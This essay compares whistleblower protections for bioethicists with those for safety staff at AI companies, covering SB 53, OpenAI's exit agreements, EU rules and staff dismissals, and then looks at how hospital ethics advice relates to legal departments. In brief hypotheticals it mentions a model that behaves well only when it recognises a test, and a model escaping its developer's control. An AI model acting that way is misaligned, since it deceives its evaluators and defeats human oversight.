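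Elliott, who taught at the university's bioethics centre, published a long account of the case in the magazine Mother Jones in 2010. He and several colleagues asked the governing board for an outside investigation. The university refused, citing earlier reviews, including an FDA inspection that had found no misconduct. Its chief lawyer asked a faculty committee how the faculty should respond to factually incorrect attacks on colleagues' research. Elliott's supporters took the question as a threat to his academic freedom. His colleague Leigh Turner also kept calling for an independent investigation, including on Impact Ethics.

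In December 2013, after more than 170 outside scholars had signed a letter of concern, the faculty senate voted for an inquiry. Two reviews followed in early 2015. A panel of outside experts found that the university's protections for research subjects were weak and that some people in the psychiatry department worked in a climate of fear. Minnesota's legislative auditor, who investigates public bodies for the state's lawmakers, found serious ethical problems and conflicts of interest in the Markingson case, though he could not establish that the trial had caused the death. He also found that university leaders had made misleading statements about the earlier reviews. The university suspended recruitment for its psychiatric drug trials.

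Tenure worked as intended for Elliott, who criticised his employer in public for years and kept his job. An ethicist on an ordinary contract might not have kept the job until the auditor arrived. But tenure gave Elliott no power to open the records or make the university answer. That took the auditor, who had legal authority over the university as a public institution, and it happened almost eleven years after Markingson's death.

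Tenure could not provide Elliott with allies either. His campaign alienated friends and colleagues, as he later described in a book about medical whistleblowers. The philosopher Kirstin Borgerson wrote on Impact Ethics about audiences who heard the facts of the case and responded with silence. Baylis had described much the same behaviour among Canadian bioethicists, few of whom had tenure, so job security can't fully explain the silence.

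Tenure and academic freedom also offer little protection against a second employer. Olivieri was a University of Toronto professor, but the hospital controlled her clinic, her staff and her post as director. When the faculty association asked the university to have her reinstated, the university replied that it had no authority to overrule the hospital. The hospital's bioethicists now hold university appointments too, which may strengthen their claim to speak freely but would not stop the hospital from ending the job that pays them.

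## Protection for AI company staff who object

AI safety researchers have no tenure, and former OpenAI staff could lose money they had already earned if they criticised the company. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a promise never to disparage OpenAI, and could not reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had earned by staying long enough. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so the company could also exclude critics from the occasional sales at which staff could turn their stakes into cash.

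Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and refused to sign, though he believed this meant giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. A hospital that dismisses an ethicist stops paying her salary, but it can't take back what it has already paid her.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and told them it would not cancel their equity. Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken back equity was a weak defence, because a threat this large can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

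### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
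2. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Current and former staff could also raise these concerns in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. A company would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding, because it would sometimes excuse staff from their confidentiality agreements. The Dalhousie bioethicists had also thought an ethicist should go public as a last resort. A company could fairly object that each employee would decide for herself when the other routes had failed. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that people should first use a good process for raising concerns anonymously, once one existed.

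OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman sat on that committee at the time and left it a few months later. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. That was a fair complaint, though the signatories could hardly be expected to break the confidentiality agreements they were protesting about.

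In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Five senators, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, asked OpenAI to describe its rules against retaliation and say who oversaw its reporting channels. Also in July, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. In October, OpenAI became the first frontier AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

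### Dangers that break no law

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model behaves well only when it recognises a test. In 2024 no American law prohibited her employer from continuing to train the model or letting thousands of staff use it. If she reported the danger and lost her job, she would have had trouble showing that she had reported a legal violation.

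California's expert working group on AI recognised this gap in 2025 but seemed to suggest closing it only where a company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that this would reward companies for writing weak policies, since their staff would have less to report. They preferred the test already used in American law for federal employees, which protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois has a similar rule for workers in general, and another federal law protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

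A drawback of this test is that a company may have to defend itself against an employee who is sincere and reasonable but wrong. However, a researcher often has to raise the alarm before anyone can be sure, and Olivieri's duty to warn her patients likewise did not depend on her being right about the drug.

### What California protects

SB 53, the California law that also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, adopted a version of this test. It gives special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This covers someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a colleague who studies the effect of AI on jobs or an engineer who trains the models without being responsible for their safety. It also doesn't cover the evaluators METR has placed inside Anthropic, because they are not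 Anthropic's employees.

Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for company staff, that these employees may report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged individual users to harm themselves could do serious damage without meeting this definition.

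Under SB 53, an employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate or make any contract that prevents such a report. OpenAI's old exit agreements would now be illegal if they stopped a safety researcher from reporting to the attorney general, though the law does not give her a right to take her concerns to a newspaper.

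Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and what they have done in response. They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not tell an officer or director whom a report accuses.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had not reported. This high standard helps an employee whose employer accuses her of breaking office rules a month after she complains. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can award her legal fees.

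Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code gives more general protection to staff in the state who work outside the safety team. It covers reports of any violation of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Kodama and Chen note that this includes violations of SB 53, such as misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so breaking the framework can be a violation of law. The incentive that worried Bullock and Arnold has therefore partly returned, because a vaguer framework leaves these employees less to report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development on their own near a danger threshold. An engineer who sees her company pass such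 a threshold may no longer be able to report it as a breach.

### Federal law and the Digital Realty ruling

Federal law is much less helpful, particularly to people who report only inside the company. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers whistleblowers double back pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act's protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC.

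An AI researcher who takes a concern to her manager first, as most employers would prefer, may therefore have no claim under that Act if the company dismisses her the next day. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of suspected fraud at public companies, but it gives a dismissed employee only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Anthropic's staff have presumably had this protection since the company went public in November 2026. It would help a researcher who thought Anthropic had misled shareholders about its safety tests, but not one who thought Anthropic had accurately described a dangerous model.

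The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. It would protect staff nationwide who tell their company or the government about a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A dismissed employee could seek her job back and double back pay, and her employment contract could not force her into private arbitration. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that advises AI company staff. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

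### The European rules

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report violations of the AI Act. Kodama and Chen explain that it applies to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so it protects a researcher in a company's Dublin or Paris office more clearly than one in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office also accepts reports through an online tool. A Californian could use the tool but would need another source of protection against dismissal.

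Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, and to remind their workers of this policy every year. They have also promised to keep their risk management staff independent and to give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. A company that pays these staff largely in its own shares might find it hard to show that it is keeping the second promise.

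The directive goes further than any of the American laws in protecting people who go public. It covers them if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the protection requested in the 2024 letter's fourth principle.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
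|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees in California who assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with authority to act |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees in California | A violation of any law | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues with authority to act |
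| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC | A violation of securities law | The SEC |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who work under EU law | A violation of the AI Act, among other laws | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |

### What the companies promise

Company policies can cover concerns that the law leaves out. OpenAI's first published policy was three pages long. AIWI reviewed it with outside experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI, which said it was already working on a revision, replaced the policy with a 13-page version. By AIWI's preliminary count, the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of the recommendations. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy that any frontier developer had published.

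The new policy creates a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as violations of OpenAI's safety framework or gaps in its testing for misuse. Senior leaders and staff with relevant expertise review these concerns, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may also review them. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and send an update within 30. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it checks on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. It does not restrict the anonymous channel to staff covered by SB 53.

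Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage the risks of more capable models. The published policy does not cover dangers that the Responsible Scaling Policy fails to anticipate, which may be the kind a safety researcher is most likely to discover first. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

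AIWI was less satisfied with the independence of OpenAI's investigators. OpenAI has moved the central role from its lawyers to its compliance team, but the policy does not make clear how independent that team is of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. It describes no separate procedure for complaints about those executives. It also has no appeal for someone who thinks the company wrongly dismissed her concern, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.

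The policy also doesn't provide for any report on how often staff use the system, what they complain about or what happens to them afterwards. Lilly at least published the number of consultations its ethics service handled and their general topics. Without such figures, a researcher at OpenAI has to judge the system by gossip and by what happened to the last person who used it. California will provide a little more information from 2027, when SB 53 requires the attorney general to start publishing an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports.

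The *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on governance and accountability, and three of the four indicators for that grade concerned whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. None of the other five did better than D-. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In 2025 Meta went to arbitration to stop a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticising the company. The Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn.

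### Choosing a route inside the company

Most worried researchers will go to a manager first, and they are usually right to. The manager may know something that resolves the worry or may fix the problem within a day. The risk is that the manager is also responsible for meeting the release date. A researcher covered by SB 53 has a legal claim if the company punishes her for the conversation, provided the danger was serious enough and she can prove she raised it.

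The anonymous channel may not hide her identity. If only four people ran a test, a report about its results has four possible authors. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure is hard to interpret because most employees report internally before they go anywhere else, and it does not give the share of internal reports that lead to retaliation. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious is still sensible, especially when company lawyers may read the complaint.

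A board of directors can overrule any manager, but employees who take concerns directly to the board can offend the managers they bypass. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the board a memo after a security incident, arguing that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies stealing its secrets. By his account, quoted in *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 blog post by Mowshowitz, human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and its stated reason was that he had leaked information in a different document. He has said the company told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. Whichever account is right, other staff will have noticed that taking a concern to the board did not guarantee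 protection from reprisal.

### Regulators and outside evaluators

The attorney general is probably the legally safest person for staff to report to, but is less able to deal with the danger. California can fine a large developer for certain violations of SB 53, but cannot order it to stop training a model merely because a researcher has reasonable fears about it. Bullock and Arnold also warned that a government without a clear procedure for handling AI disclosures might fail to use them. They recommended a secure hotline or office, which would reassure companies about their trade secrets and make it more likely that someone competent read the report.

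Since evaluators such as METR began working with developers, researchers have also been able to take a concern to an outsider who understands the technology and has a legitimate reason to ask. The case of three OpenAI researchers shows how uncertain this route is. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (recounted in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said the same day that its investigation had confirmed the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

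The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied this a week later in an open letter. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face hack, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

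OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not elaborate on the alleged violations. A company may have good reasons not to publish evidence against former employees, and confidentiality rules matter when the secrets include how to build a dangerous model. But nobody outside OpenAI has examined the evidence, so the public cannot tell whether the company dismissed the three for being careless with secrets or for criticizing it.

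SB 53 may be of little use to safety researchers who speak to outside evaluators. The law probably covers these researchers, but outside evaluators are not among the people it lets them report to. Even a researcher whom OpenAI had assigned to speak to METR would be relying on OpenAI's view of what she was allowed to say. California has already decided to approve evaluators, so it could fix this quite easily by adding the approved ones to SB 53's list of protected recipients.

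The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work and speak as they had before. The Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and advises OpenAI's executives. It is a doubtful place to appeal because the company's leaders could override it, a power the *AI Safety Index* (2026) had already urged OpenAI to end.

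Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face hack in August, though OpenAI had invited METR in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, but the request had no legal force.

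### Going public

Staff who speak to the public in general terms have had less trouble. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Because company leaders had also signed, an ordinary employee took little risk by adding her name, but she would have risked more by signing a letter that described a particular fault in her own company's next model.

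Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure under which it took place, but he did not call it fake.

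Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Giving up the equity made him more credible than a critic who still held shares, although it doesn't show that he was right about the risk. SB 53's special protection probably would not have covered him, because he helped build models and was not responsible for assessing their dangers.

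Two senior researchers who had stayed at Anthropic answered him in public and largely agreed. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, confirmed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Both spoke for themselves, not for the company. Their statements suggest that senior staff at Anthropic can speak very frankly about the danger in general, which few drug company ethicists could have done about their employer's main product.

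David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), is that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

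David Robinson told NPR that the culture at OpenAI was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He objected that the company strengthens its practices after each failure. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which does not really answer his objection. If he is right, a reporting channel would not have helped him much, because such channels are designed for a particular wrong that somebody can investigate, and he was complaining about how the whole company worked.

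Other staff have spoken to reporters anonymously. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. Axios gave no number of employees, and readers can't tell how close the sources were to the models. But the report suggests that serious doubts extend well beyond the few people who have resigned.

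### Leaving or staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. As well as giving moral advice, he was openly recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

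His point about shipping is the strongest argument for leaving. A good safety team makes a model more acceptable to customers and regulators, so its work may bring forward the release of something that nobody fully understands. Leaving also frees a researcher from the influence of her shares and her manager, and from most of the wish to please her colleagues. Experienced researchers are also hard to replace, so development might slow if enough of them left together.

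Bengio accepted that there are reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Outside evaluators also rely on insiders. METR based its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing partly on interviews with people there, and such interviews would be less useful if everyone who shared METR's concerns had left. A company may also replace someone who leaves with someone less worried, or not replace them at all. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders resigned, and Axon's ethics board lost most of its critics when nine members left.

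Whether the case for staying or leaving is stronger depends largely on the person's job. Coxon was helping to make models more capable, and he stopped doing so when he left. An evaluator who leaves removes a check on the company, so she should want some assurance that her work outside will do more good. Robinson's position was harder to judge because his safety reports informed the public but also helped the company launch products that he had come to think it was releasing too fast.

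Staying makes sense only if the researcher will object when it matters. Coxon told Time that many of his former colleagues had become fatalistic, accepting the AI race as inevitable and concentrating on making their own part of the work as safe as they could. A researcher who thinks this way could stay through one compromise after another, because each is small compared with the race as a whole. She could partly guard against this by deciding beforehand what would make her resign and telling a friend outside the company. She would still need legal protection, though legal rights don't ensure that she will object.

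### Compared with bioethicists

The most obvious protection AI staff lack is tenure. Elliott could criticise the University of Minnesota for years and keep his job, whereas an OpenAI researcher who did the same would keep hers only as long as the company tolerated it. AI staff also have no professional code to cite when a manager asks for a milder report, and no standard description of their role. Lacking these documents probably matters less than it seems, because there is no well-known case of one saving a bioethicist's job.

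Safety researchers' skills give them more security than most bioethicists have. A hospital ethicist who loses her post may find only a handful of similar jobs in the country, while several companies and non-profits are competing for experienced safety researchers. But the best-paid offers come from other AI developers, which may not make them to a researcher known for going to the press.

Wealth can make staff independent or discourage them from speaking out. A researcher with millions of dollars in shares that she is free to sell can afford to resign and pay a lawyer. If her shares have not yet vested, she loses them by leaving, so she has a reason to wait a few months, and perhaps a few more after that. Coxon, for example, could have waited two months before resigning. To encourage candor, companies could let part of a safety employee's unvested equity vest if she resigns over a documented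 safety concern, though someone independent would have to decide which resignations qualify.

SB 53 gives AI safety staff in California a protection designed for their work, including monthly updates on complaints they raise. The state also protects hospital workers who complain about unsafe care, but neither that rule nor the bioethics societies' codes require hospitals to give ethicists such updates. AI staff have the better law on paper, though so far there is no prominent case in which one of them has used it to keep a job.

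Olivieri had help from a doctors' defence association and a faculty association, and her example suggests that AI company staff who object will also need organised help. AIWI offers them a modest equivalent. It puts them in touch with lawyers who work for free, gives grants towards their defence, and lets them ask independent experts about a concern anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Access to these experts would be particularly useful to a researcher who can't tell whether she has found a serious danger or misunderstood a test, because she could find out before risking her job.

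## Keeping hospital ethics advice apart from legal and risk departments

Most hospital ethicists spend far more time advising on individual patients than in disputes with their employer. This advice can also lose its independence if the hospital's legal, compliance and risk management departments influence it. Even an honest, competent lawyer can turn a discussion about a patient into one about a lawsuit. Many bioethicists therefore want hospitals to keep ethics advice separate from these departments.

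### From the request to the patient's record

A hospital ethics consultation usually begins when a doctor, nurse or relative asks for help with a disagreement or doubt about a patient's care. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018. Every hospital with an active service let anyone involved in a case request a consultation. Only 2 per cent required the permission of the doctor in charge, though 55 per cent required the service to notify that doctor first. *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation* calls it unwise to proceed without the doctor's knowledge. It also reports that patients and insurers are almost never charged.

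In about two-thirds of hospitals, a small team usually handles ethics consultations. Nearly half of the people who do this work are doctors or nurses, and most of the others are social workers, chaplains, administrators or other health workers. They read the patient's medical record and talk to staff, and usually to the patient or family. They recommend a single best course of action in 46 per cent of cases and describe a range of acceptable ones in 50 per cent. Their advice is seldom binding. They note the consultation in the patient's record in 81 per cent of cases and keep an internal record in 91 per cent.

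### One patient, two questions

*How Hospital Leaders and Risk Managers Can Nurture Ethics-Driven Lawyering* (McGrath, DeRenzo and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient dying in intensive care of cancer that has spread widely. A ventilator keeps her breathing. Her doctors think removing it and keeping her comfortable would be best for her. Her surrogate, the relative who makes decisions for her because she no longer can, demands that they do everything possible, and the family threatens to get a lawyer.

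| | Ethics consultant | Hospital lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What ought the hospital to do for this patient? | What could expose the hospital to a lawsuit or a penalty? |
| The surrogate | What does she know about the patient's wishes, and why does she distrust the doctors? | What authority does state law give her, and where does it end? |
| The ventilator | Does it give the patient something she would value? | Would removing it fall within accepted medical practice? |

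The consultant may discover that the surrogate once saw the patient recover after other doctors had predicted her death. The consultant may also learn that the patient had said she wanted to live as long as possible by any means, and might then advise the doctors to continue treatment. Jordan Potter, who directs ethics at a hospital network in Indianapolis, similarly says in Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians’ Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful*, that a good consultation can lead to the conclusion that staff must honour a patient's known wish for aggressive treatment, even if the doctor who requested the consultation hoped to set limits.

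Suppose instead that the patient had said she would hate to die attached to a machine. The consultant would then probably advise removing the ventilator. A hurried lawyer might still advise doing what the surrogate asks, because the surrogate has legal authority and complying avoids a lawsuit. The patient would receive treatment she had not wanted because her surrogate can threaten to sue and she cannot.

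McGrath and colleagues, two of whom have law degrees, call the harm done by such advice "nomicogenic", from a Greek word for lawyer. They think a better lawyer would tell the doctors that removing the ventilator is well within accepted practice, that the surrogate's authority has limits and that the legal risk is low. Hospitals have reason to worry about lawsuits, since the average closed claim from an intensive care unit cost about $350,000, according to an insurer's 2015 report. But when a lawyer describes a small risk accurately, the doctors are free to discuss what is best for the patient.

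In 2015, five professional societies published a process for disputes between doctors and a patient's surrogate over stopping treatment. Experts in ethics or in the care of dying patients join the discussions early. If the disagreement persists, the hospital explains the process to the surrogate, gets a second medical opinion and has a committee hear both sides. If the committee agrees with the doctors, the hospital offers to help find another hospital and tells the surrogate she can go to court. The doctors stop the treatment only if neither route succeeds. Blunt legal advice at the start can lead the doctors to give in before any of these steps take place.

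### Annas and "ethical cover"

Hospital ethics committees exist partly because doctors feared lawsuits. *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts* (Annas and Grodin, 2016) traces them to the 1976 case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents wanted her doctors to remove her ventilator, but the doctors refused unless they were assured that nobody could sue them. New Jersey's Supreme Court gave the doctors immunity on condition that a hospital ethics committee agreed she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness.

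No other state gave committees this power, but hospitals liked the idea of settling disputes outside court. *Attorneys on Bioethics Committees* (Bateman, 1995) cites surveys in which the share of hospitals with a committee rose from 1 per cent in 1982 to 60 per cent in 1985. At the time, the federal government was intervening in decisions about treating disabled newborns, and hospitals wanted to show that they could review such decisions themselves.

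In 1991 the health lawyer George Annas warned in an article that ethics committees had moved from offering "ethical comfort" to offering "ethical cover". According to the summary in *Abstracts of Note* (1992), he argued that their main function was to protect their institution, and suggested renaming them "risk management" or "liability control" committees. He also argued that they made decisions for which no individual was responsible, and that they encouraged lay people to practise law without the procedures that protect people in court. He wanted committees to leave legal questions alone and "begin where the law ends".

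A hospital that uses its ethics committee for ethical cover resembles the companies Elliott criticized for showing off their ethics consultants, except that the hospital's audience is a judge or a family's lawyer. Annas and Grodin thought a lawsuit has close to zero chance of success when an expert committee has found the proposed solution consistent with good practice. A hospital therefore has a strong reason to want its committee's agreement, even if the committee reasons badly.

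A lawyer can also end an ethical discussion without meaning to. Bateman quotes a recorded committee meeting about a newborn who would probably have severe brain damage. One doctor asked another how such children fared, to help decide how far to treat the child. An attorney interrupted to say that federal rules did not let them consider the child's quality of life, and that "we can't do it whether we like it or not". Neither doctor spoke again during the meeting. We can't tell from one recording how often this happens, but the tape was later used to train new committee members, who may have learned to keep quiet too.

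The hospital's lawyer also has a conflict of interest, because she owes loyalty to the hospital and the committee may give advice that exposes it to liability. Bateman quotes a handbook that rules out hospital counsel as a committee member under any circumstances. But in a 1989 survey he cites, 39 per cent of committees included the hospital's attorney and only 12 per cent included an outside lawyer.

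Nancy King, a law graduate who teaches health policy at Wake Forest University, takes a more moderate view in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Hospital counsel*. She says it is usually a bad idea for legal or risk management staff to sit on an ethics committee in their official roles, because their duty to the hospital may distract from the committee's work. But she has served with thoughtful lawyers and risk managers who explained the law and hospital policy without arguing for whatever suited the hospital. Her experience is a good reason not to distrust everyone from those departments, but a weaker reason to give the departments a permanent seat, since the next person to fill it may be less thoughtful.

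### Why ethicists still need lawyers

An ethicist who ignores the law can give harmful advice. State laws differ on who may decide for a patient and by what standard, and McGrath and colleagues note that clinicians seldom know these laws in detail. If a consultant wrongly told doctors that they could disregard a patient's surrogate, the doctors might break the law and deprive the family of a chance to object. Bateman would let an ethics committee ask more of doctors than the law requires, but would not let it recommend anything clearly illegal.

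He proposes that the committee first work out which options are ethically acceptable, and that the lawyer then explain the legal position on each. This order would have let the two doctors in the recorded meeting finish their conversation, although they might still have had to reject the option they preferred.

Legal ideas can also make ethics advice fairer. Feutz-Harter, a nurse and healthcare lawyer whose opposing article *Abstracts of Note* also summarises, thought committees could respond faster than courts. But she wanted them to protect patients' confidentiality, notify the people involved, let them attend and offer evidence, and make sure somebody represented the patient. These safeguards come from court procedure and protect the family as much as the hospital.

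Lawyers can also refer cases to ethicists. Will Schupmann, a doctoral student in sociology at the University of California, Los Angeles, interviewed 31 clinical ethicists in 2021. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* reports that some hospital attorneys routinely involved an ethicist when a clinician asked for legal guidance. A doctor whose patient's family has threatened to sue may well call the legal office first. If the lawyers and ethicists never talk, the ethicist may hear of the case only after the doctors have given in to the family.

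The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt doubted that hospital ethics could be separated from law. In a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, he argued that the ethics of secular hospital consultants is simply the ethics established in law and public policy. The ventilator case counts against this view, because the law may allow the doctors either to continue treatment or to begin the process of ending it, and they still have to choose.

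### Arrangements in use

At the University of California, Davis, Alexander Kon described the legal office and the ethics service as "completely separated". His committee asked the hospital's lawyers for advice when a case raised a legal question, and each side occasionally attended the other's meetings. Lawyers and retired judges had served on the committee, but as ordinary members. Kon thought that having hospital counsel as a member would help consultants know when their advice raised legal problems, but that consultants might then overestimate their legal knowledge and start giving legal advice. Paula Goodman-Crews, of the health system Kaiser, preferred lawyers with no connection to hospital risk, such as local academics. Her solution seems best, because the committee gets someone who can spot a legal problem and has no duty to protect the hospital.

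A separate reporting line keeps the legal department from supervising the ethicists. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) reports, from the same national survey, that the chief executive oversaw ethics work in 28 per cent of hospitals, the chief medical officer in 24 per cent, the chief nursing officer in 19 per cent and the chief operating officer in 5 per cent. The remaining 24 per cent named somebody else, and the published figures do not show how many of these were lawyers. A chief executive also worries about lawsuits, so reporting to one limits the lawyers' influence more than the hospital's.

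In 29 per cent of hospitals, the ethics programme also covered regulatory compliance. Some bioethicists favour combining such functions, because separate offices can each assume that another will handle a problem. A narrow remit can also leave problems unexamined, as at Lilly, where the ethics committee could not discuss marketing. But staff may be less candid with an ethicist whose office also checks whether they have followed the rules.

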